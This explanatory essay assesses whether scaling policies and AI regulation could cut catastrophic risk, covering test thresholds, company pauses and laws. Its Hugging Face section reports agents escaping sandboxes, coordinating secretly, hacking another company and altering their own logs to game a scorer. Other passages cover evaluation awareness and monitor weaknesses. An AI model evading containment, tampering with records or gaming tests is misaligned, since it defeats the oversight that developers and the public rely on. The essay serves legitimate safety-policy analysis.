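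A commenter on Christiano's post objected to the assumption about knowing every category of risk, arguing that solving all the known problems was not enough for safety. The commenter compared it to training an AI system on the questions in its own exam, since success on known problems proves little about the ones researchers haven't thought of. Christiano accepted that unknown dangers were a valid reason for concern. But he thought that a developer would not stop until somebody persuaded developers and governments that such dangers could cause a catastrophe, and that pointing to the possibility would not be enough.

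### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the estimates is exact only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. People more often estimate each step in general, such as how good the tests are or how long international agreements last, and multiply the averages. This gives the wrong answer when the same facts affect more than one step.

The AI Futures Project tried to write a good ending to its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, that didn't rely on solving alignment in a slowdown of two or three months. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team struggled to write anything that seemed realistic, because a long slowdown needed such favourable geopolitical assumptions. A harder alignment problem therefore lowers both s, because a stop of any given length is less likely to be enough, and h, because people have to hold the stop for longer.

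Multiplying the averages of h and s understates the benefit when failures cluster in the same worlds. Suppose people always recognise the danger, and h and s are both 0.9 in half of the would-be catastrophes and both 0.3 in the other half. Each averages 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 0.36, which implies that risk falls by a factor of about 1.6. But the regime prevents 81% of the catastrophes in the easier half and 9% in the harder half, or 45% overall, so risk falls by a factor of 1.8.

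The error can also run the other way. Christiano expected that evidence of alignment being hard would make a stop more feasible, in which case h would be highest where s is lowest. If h is 0.9 and s is 0.3 in half of the worlds, and the values are swapped in the other half, the regime saves only 27% of the worlds and risk falls by a factor of about 1.4.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for the long slowdown it had earlier found hard to write. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) until about 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists both Lifland and Greenblatt as authors. The plan is more ambitious than a scaling policy, but Kokotajlo, another author, still put the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%. Because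 the risk without the plan can't exceed 100%, his estimate implies that the plan would reduce it less than sevenfold.

The formula also leaves out any harm that a stop might cause. Christiano thought the effects would be ambiguous if only the West paused large training runs while factories kept making AI chips. Development could move to places with laxer rules, and companies could use the extra hardware to catch up quickly afterwards. One commenter disputed this, arguing that demand from AI companies drives investment in chips, so a pause in scaling would slow chip production too. Kokotajlo warned that if an international agreement broke down, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would still threaten people while they waited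 for AI that might help prevent them.

Some of this harm would fall on futures that would have been safe anyway, which the formula doesn't count. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, so that 90 futures in 100 would be safe without the regime. The regime cuts the other 10 catastrophes to 1, but its stops cause a catastrophe in 1% of the safe futures. That adds 0.9 catastrophes, for a total of 1.9, so risk falls by a factor of 5.3 instead of 10. With a baseline of 60% and the same assumptions, only 40 futures would have been safe, and risk still falls by a factor of 9.4. The harm done by unnecessary stops therefore matters most to people who think the baseline risk is low, and for them a standard that rejects many safe systems may have a real downside.

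Some clear warnings would lead governments to act even without the regime. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before AI killed a tenth of the world's population, though others disagreed. If the optimists are right, governments would prevent many catastrophes after clear warnings anyway, so we shouldn't credit the regime with preventing them.

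This makes d lower than it first appears. If tests give a clear warning in time in 90 of 100 dangerous worlds, and governments would respond well enough in 60 of those 90 without any scaling policy, then 40 worlds are still heading for catastrophe, 30 with a warning and 10 without. A regime that relies on warnings can save at most 30 of those 40, so d is 0.75 rather than 0.9, and risk can fall by at most a factor of 4.

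## Would tests reveal danger before a catastrophe?

Some sign of danger would probably appear before most AI catastrophes, but people might misread it or not be looking at the stage when it appears. In 2025 and 2026 the leading companies raised several alarms about what their models could do. But in July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking abilities, about six weeks after OpenAI staff had first seen agents getting round their restrictions. Both facts are relevant to estimating d, the share of would-be catastrophes that people recognise in time, which must be at least 0.9 for risk to fall tenfold.

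### Setting the alarm early

Advocates of scaling policies argue that a company doesn't have to find the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous, because it can set its threshold well below that point, so that tests trigger it while the model is still unable to cause a catastrophe. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's first threshold would trigger early enough at "well over 90%".

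That threshold included early signs of autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. In a comment that appears to be his, Christiano said he had recommended replication as a test because it was probably easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as superhuman weapons research or organising a coup, so a model that couldn't replicate probably couldn't do those things. But he also thought that once a model could replicate, there would be a meaningful chance of catastrophe unless much more comprehensive tests were in place by then. He called Anthropic's first tests "extremely rough and preliminary".

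A commenter who had helped draft the testing method broadly agreed with Christiano's figure but thought the test conditions mattered a great deal. In the commenter's view, a model should count as passing a task even if it succeeds only 10% of the time, and testers should spend about $1,000 on computing for each task, give the model good supporting software, and train it further on similar tasks. These conditions bring out abilities that ordinary use might not show, so the tests warn of danger earlier.

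The 10% rule makes sense because an attacker can try again. Someone who lets a model attempt a task 20 times, with a 10% chance of success each time, has an 88% chance of at least one success. Testers also need many attempts. If they run the task only 10 times, they will see no successes 35% of the time and may conclude that the model can't do it. With 30 attempts, they will see none only 4% of the time.

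The safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy was smaller than it looks. In the earlier example, tests raise the alarm at 100 or more units of effective compute, Heron is expected to become dangerous at 600, and the company tests at every fourfold increase. In the worst case, it tests Heron just below 100 units, finds nothing, and tests again just below 400. The second test then comes in time only if the company has overestimated the dangerous level by a factor of no more than 1.5 (600 ÷ 400). If Heron actually becomes dangerous at 300, it can pass that point during training between the two tests. The same commenter listed criticism of the fourfold interval among the criticisms that would be most useful to hear.

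### What tests can miss

A test can only cover a danger that somebody has thought of. If testers check Heron for help with biological weapons, hacking and replication, they learn little about other dangers, even from a hundred clean results. Strict critics want developers to show that no unforeseen problem could cause a catastrophe, so the dispute becomes about who bears the burden of proof.

Tests of general abilities could reveal some dangers that nobody had listed, because most ways for an AI system to cause a catastrophe would require it to carry out long plans, acquire resources and overcome obstacles. Greenblatt wrote in *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* that he wasn't very worried about unknown dangers. He worried more that AI systems would interfere with the tests, though he thought testers could mostly deal with this by checking whether a model was capable of interfering.

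His partner in that dialogue, Habryka, was more concerned about the companies. He accepted that researchers could roughly identify how much computing power makes a typical system dangerous. But a scaling policy gives a company a reason to find a system that passes, and such a system is no longer typical. For example, a test might wrongly pass 10% of dangerous models. If a company can retrain Heron and resubmit it after every failure, and each version has the same 10% chance, Heron will more likely than not pass within seven attempts without becoming any safer. Habryka doubted that any test could withstand billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure.

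Greenblatt agreed that tests for permission to move forward were "very tricky". He claimed that testers could tell when a model might have reached a dangerous level, but not that their tests would withstand a determined effort to hide a model's abilities. He thought testers could warn of danger before the risk of doom exceeded 1%, without being extremely conservative, though 0.1% might be harder. That is about the precision Christiano needs, since his tenfold reduction leaves a risk of about 1%. But Greenblatt was describing the risk at one point in development, and the total over many models and companies could be higher.

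This exchange depends on the difference between showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous and showing that a capable model is safe. If Heron can't help anyone make a weapon under the best conditions testers can devise, its tendencies don't matter much. Once it can help, its makers need another argument, which might be that its safeguards would stop it from doing serious harm or that it has no tendency to try. Greenblatt thought the technology of 2023 was very far from letting anyone confidently judge the tendencies of powerful AI systems. If testers tried hard to provoke bad behaviour and failed, he considered that real evidence, "though not amazing".

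This narrows the disagreement about d. Even Habryka, a sceptic of scaling policies, was quite confident that people would get plenty of evidence of misaligned AI systems within a few years, and he wanted to know what they would do with it. Both men were much less sure about the later tests used to decide whether a company could carry on. If reviewers wrongly clear a system that then causes a catastrophe, that lowers d just as missing the danger in the first place does. If most would-be catastrophes come from systems far above the first threshold, the "well over 90%" for that threshold covers only the easier part of the problem.

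Models can also improve after testing, as users write better prompts, connect them to new tools, and train them further. The commenter on test conditions thought there was perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that such work could overcome the key limitations of 2023's AI agents, and for that reason would not have published the weights of new models. Lifland worried similarly about models whose weights anyone can download. Christiano replied that a good policy would restrict models by their dangerous abilities rather than their size, but Lifland's concern was that those abilities would grow after release.

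Heron's makers might test it at 90 units, trigger no alarm, and publish the weights. If outsiders' improvements then doubled its effective compute each year, Heron would reach the equivalent of 180 units after one year, 360 after two and 720 after three. It would have passed the dangerous level of 600 without anyone training a new model. Once the weights are public, the makers can't retest Heron and then add safeguards or withdraw it, as they could if they had kept the weights private. A regulator would therefore need a lower threshold for models with public weights.

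### When a company can't rule danger out

By 2025, companies were finding it hard to show that a model was too weak to be dangerous. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological and similar weapons. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them, though it had not established this.

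OpenAI reached the same position on hacking in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results and expert advice. On 1 September, after 25 more days of evidence and testing, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

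These declarations support the advocates' case. When a company treats an inconclusive result as an alarm, a poor test leads to more protection, and d rises. For Astra, the warning also came before release. But the company still decides how much doubt is enough, and a competitor under more pressure might conclude from similar results that it has ruled the danger out. In a regulator-backed regime, the authority would have to make that decision.

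An inconclusive warning may also be less persuasive than a clear one. Christiano thought strong evidence of danger would make a long pause much more feasible, though he didn't know whether even that would be enough. Being unable to rule out danger may lead one company to tighten its security for a few weeks, but governments would probably want stronger evidence before they halted an industry for years. So a precautionary declaration can raise d more than it raises h, the chance that somebody imposes a response that holds.

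Tests are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was already "at least 16 hours". Testers can still raise an alarm when a model reaches the top of the scale, but they can't tell how far above it the model is. That matters for a policy with several thresholds, because a model slightly over one threshold may need better filters, while a model far over it may need security that no company yet has.

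Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. A model may notice a test without cheating on it, but awareness makes good behaviour harder to interpret because the model might behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

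Evaluation awareness threatens tests of a model's tendencies more than tests of its dangerous abilities. A model can pass a test of tendencies just by behaving well while it is being watched, whereas to mislead a test of abilities it has to hide what it can do, which testers can counter by training it to do well on similar tasks. Greater awareness therefore does the most damage to the evidence that companies need once they can no longer show that their models are too weak to be dangerous. The 20.6% comes from one training run, so we can't use it to estimate how often models mislead their testers, but the tenfold rise suggests that developers can't assume the problem will stay small as training continues.

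### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test in which AI agents try to break into software through a particular flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the isolated computing environments it relied on failed to contain the models.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had intended them to work separately. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. (Greenblatt is the researcher who thought in 2023 that scaling policies might cut risk fivefold. The other two work at METR.) Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated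 scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI published a technical report in August that shows how much warning it had.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training and found a way onto the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
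| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal service during a hacking test | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Rebuilt their message board, got back onto the internet and found Hugging Face login credentials | Did not detect the activity |
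| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the activity |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert, began stopping the tests and connected the agents to the attack |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several of its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

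This was far short of a catastrophe, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Someone who shares Christiano's view can fairly point out that a smaller failure revealed the danger first. It also led to action, including a pause in some of OpenAI's training. If AI systems usually fail in small, visible ways before they can fail in large ones, d could be high.

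But the earlier warnings had not led anyone to prevent the attack. A team had noticed the messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July break-in did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and changed this to "should have" in its public summary. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

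OpenAI uses automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write while they work, but it wasn't running them on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the investigation to get better at catching this kind of behaviour. Still, they would have had evidence to read, since some agents wrote openly that what they were doing was outside their task or unethical.

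That also makes the incident an easy case for detection. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and earlier activity had crashed an internal service. Some agents worked on altering the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations they saw were small trials, and the reasoning they read was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. An AI system that was trying to deceive its developers would leave fewer signs. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice agents that made little effort to hide from its staff, so it can't be relied on to quickly catch agents that try to hide.

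In 2023 Greenblatt proposed checking whether models were capable of interfering with the tests. Some of these agents were, so by his standard testers can no longer take their results on trust. The agents were trying to score higher. That kind of cheating makes a model look more capable on a test of dangerous abilities, which triggers the alarm sooner, but on a test of good behaviour it could get a dangerous model cleared. Habryka had worried about companies that learn to pass tests, but a model can also learn to do so without anyone at the company wanting it to. OpenAI had not set out to produce a model that cheats. It found that attempts to get round the limits of a task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that the training had then reinforced them.

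The incident also gives some support to the objection about unknown dangers. A test that scores agents one at a time measures what one agent can do, but Wijk and colleagues thought the group had reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents ruined their own chances of completing their tasks to get information for the others. People had thought about groups of AI agents before, and OpenAI trained its models to collaborate, but its test was not designed to measure what hundreds of supposedly separate agents could do together.

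The independent investigation was limited. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined only dates set by the company and questions agreed with it. They could not question the main model, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they described those agents as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. That account is unflattering, so there is little reason to think the company exaggerated it.

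### Testing can be dangerous too

A regulator who inspected models only before release would never have examined the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI built it for internal research and did not intend to release it. The harm occurred during testing meant to inform decisions about safeguards, so a rule that took effect at release would have been too late for any model in that test.

Test conditions that help reveal danger early can also make the test itself riskier. Advocates want testers to remove safeguards, use a lot of computing power and push the model as hard as they can. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used exceptionally high reasoning effort. Most of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems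 could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

A developer can't leave those protections on during every test, because it would then learn less about what a thief could do with the stolen weights. It therefore needs to contain the model before it knows how dangerous the model is. In the Heron example, the company tightens security only after the alarm sounds. A safer rule would require the company to have enough security in place before the test to contain what the model might be able to do if the alarm sounds.

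OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or testing. For models of Astra's class, it also monitors all their other internal tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening safeguards "across all stages of the training process". But OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them.

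### How high could d be?

People will recognise a danger in time only if a sign appears, somebody is checking at that stage, and those who see the sign understand it. The "well over 90%" estimate is mainly about the first condition. The table below uses 97% for this estimate and invented figures for the rest. The last column assumes that every response stays in place and is enough, so it shows the largest cut in risk each rule could achieve.

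| Rule | A sign appears | Checks cover that stage | People understand it | d | Largest possible reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only before release | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Checks from training onwards | 0.97 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| The same, with better handling of alarms | 0.97 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | about 13 |

The 0.7 in the top row reflects an assumption that 30% of would-be catastrophes begin before release. Nobody knows the true share, but if it is more than 10%, tests run only before release can't cut the risk tenfold, however accurate they are. The share will probably grow as companies use their most capable models internally for longer, to write code and do research.

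The 0.8 for understanding is just as uncertain. One incident at one company isn't enough to estimate how often people misread warnings, and OpenAI's staff will presumably take the next one more seriously. But in June they had an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue, so 0.95 would be hard to reach, and harder still if models became better at hiding what they were doing. Even if Christiano's estimate of whether a sign appears is right, d could be well below 0.9.

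Handling alarms better mostly means deciding in advance what to do when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on part of one Hugging Face system to having administrator-level access across several. A regulator that reviews test results every few months could not respond that quickly. It would have to require continuous monitoring inside the company and make sure the people on duty had the authority to stop a run.

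## How close are today's laws and company policies to the regime the estimates assume?

By November 2026, no regulator had the full set of powers that the optimistic estimates assume. Companies publish capability thresholds, and California requires the largest companies to follow what they publish, but the companies write these rules and can change them. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, and each decided for itself when to stop and restart. The European Union comes closest to the assumed regime, because it can fine a developer heavily and order a model off its market.

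Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt wrote out a full specification. But a sevenfold or tenfold cut in risk needs almost every step to work, and that seems to require six things:

- The developer cannot loosen the thresholds or the required protection on its own, or it could move the line whenever a model came close to it.
- Somebody outside the company checks the tests and the safeguards.
- The law obliges the developer to stop when protection isn't ready, and somebody else decides when it may resume.
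- Breaking the rules costs more than stopping does.
- The rules cover every rival that could build an equally dangerous model.
- The rules cover training and internal use as well as release.

Outside checks and coverage of internal use mostly help people recognise danger in time (d), while the others mostly make a lasting response more likely (h).

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this commitment to the conditional pause in the policy's first version.

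Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separately lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most for AI that speeds up AI research. AI reaches this threshold when it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic thinks a developer at that point should be able to argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor the company's own chief executive could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's plan for itself would not guarantee that it could make this argument. The company plans to research much stronger security,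 keep complete logs of its AI development, test Claude's behaviour systematically and publish reports on all this.

Anthropic did keep a duty to delay in two situations:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
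- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is as good as theirs.

Suppose Heron has passed the research threshold, its makers can't yet secure the weights, and a rival with poor security is three months behind. With a rival that close, the makers don't count as clearly ahead, and they don't have to match a company whose security is poor, so they have no duty to wait. Under the older policy they would have had to stop. One such competitor is enough to lift the duty, and this is likely to be the normal situation. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

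Anthropic said it made the change partly because its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness, and that no single company could provide some of the protection it had once envisaged. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this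 would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might end up less safe.

If a careful company's stop can make things worse, a policy that binds only one company can't greatly reduce risk, which is a strong argument for a regulator. Anthropic drew that conclusion too, and wrote that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. The reasoning is more troubling when a company uses it to excuse going ahead, because the company itself judges whether its rivals are careless enough to release it from waiting, and it earns more if it decides they are. Anthropic added one check, requiring both its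 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to explicitly approve the risk report when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the loss of the stopping commitment among his reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Amodei replied by citing choices such as supporting SB 53, filtering biology questions very aggressively and delaying the company's Mythos model. thezvi, who reviews the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these were major sacrifices, though he suspected that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Such sacrifices are good evidence of what a company's present leaders want, but weaker evidence of what it will do under more pressure or different leaders, which are the cases a binding commitment is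 supposed to cover.

### How easily a company can change its own rules

Anthropic had loosened its policy before version 3.0. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stronger safeguards, it widened the group of insiders that its security standard did not have to protect against.

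The 2024 revision, which came within thirteen months of the policy's publication, matters more for the estimates because Anthropic also changed autonomous replication from a trigger for stronger protection into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't need the stronger standard. Christiano's "well over 90%" was about a threshold that included replication.

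Not every change loosened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. It also made clear that it could pause even when its policy did not require it. It went further in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, writing that in such cases it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. A regulator might well have agreed to many of these revisions, including some that loosened the rules. But Anthropic needs only its board's approval, after consultation with the trust, to change the policy, so nobody outside the company had to agree.

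On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold for AI research (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

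Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was sure that any model had crossed it, which is a success for early warning. But the declaration did not automatically trigger a stop. Even the requirement for outside review may not apply yet, because version 3.0 requires it only when a risk report both covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

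### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work for safety reasons during the year.

| Company | What it held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff access to a model trained for very long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed | Not given; disclosed on 20 July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra had reached the "Critical" level | Two weeks; announced on 18 August |
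| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Security and alignment work | Several weeks; disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Failures in internal safety tests | Still on hold on 18 November |
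| Anthropic | Main training run for its next model, planned for November | A higher standard of safety and security | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's loss of confidence in the long-running model. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests. The August pause was broader. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that it was the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent the time strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring, then restarted smaller runs before the largest one.

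In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so this pause lasted no more than eleven days. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

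Anthropic disclosed its summer pause in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its later delay is unusual because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible worry about one prompted it. Mathur reports that Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

These episodes are evidence against the most cynical view of companies. In 2026, two companies that were competing hard with each other paused unilaterally, something Greenblatt had come to doubt companies would do. They also accepted continuing burdens. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

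But the stops were short and partial, and most of them followed an embarrassing failure. Only the August pause followed evidence that a model might have reached a threshold written in advance. The Hugging Face attack also prompted that pause, so we don't know whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough by itself. We also can't learn much from these stops about one lasting years. Anthropic's chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that people should start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across companies and countries.

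A six-week delay is also small compared with how much the work has sped up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company that did no work for six weeks of the year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in the year before (2 × 46 ÷ 52). Anthropic is delaying one training run, not all its research, so it will probably lose less than six weeks of progress.

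No regulator ordered any of these pauses, and none had to approve the restarts. Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who also answer for its revenue, can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October.

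Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's systems in a pilot earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said in October that they had not verified the fixes. In a regulator-backed regime, an authority would normally want that verification before it let training resume.

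Outsiders can find it hard to establish even basic facts about who does a company's safety work. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases, wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and trained its most advanced models without live internet access. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is much closer to what Greenblatt had in mind in 2023 than most earlier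 company practice was. But the document describes OpenAI's current practice, not the rewritten framework, and the reviewers are still internal.

### What the laws require

A law can require a developer to publish its safety rules, follow them, let somebody audit them, or stop when the rules aren't enough. American state laws mostly require the first two.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds, protective measures, security and the risks of internal use. They must also report serious safety incidents and send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. The law doesn't require an audit or set a threshold at which a developer must stop. A developer may change its framework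 if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. If Heron's developer earns $20 billion a year, the maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. Delaying an important model by two weeks would probably cost the company far more.

The duty to comply also depends on which document a company chooses as its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for regulators, alongside their better-known safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the assessment of released models, and of internal models only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight. Calvin complained that Anthropic's equivalent is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. A company that breaks a promise found only in its scaling policy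 may therefore not have broken the rules that California enforces. This separation often leaves the strongest commitments without a penalty, but it makes some sense, because a company would make fewer ambitious promises if it could be fined for breaking any of them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's model. Legislators first passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have created a legal duty not to proceed, at least with release. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this duty but kept the requirements for publication, compliance and incident reporting, as well as fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations.

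Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, whereas California relies largely on incident reports and whistleblowers to reveal this. But an audit of compliance won't prevent something dangerous that the framework permits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so the bill rewarded developers for accepting checks but did not require any developer to stop work on a model.

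The EU's AI Act goes considerably further. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and require developers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale, have it withdrawn, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's makers, 3% is $600 million, or about eleven days of revenue, and losing the European market could cost them much more.

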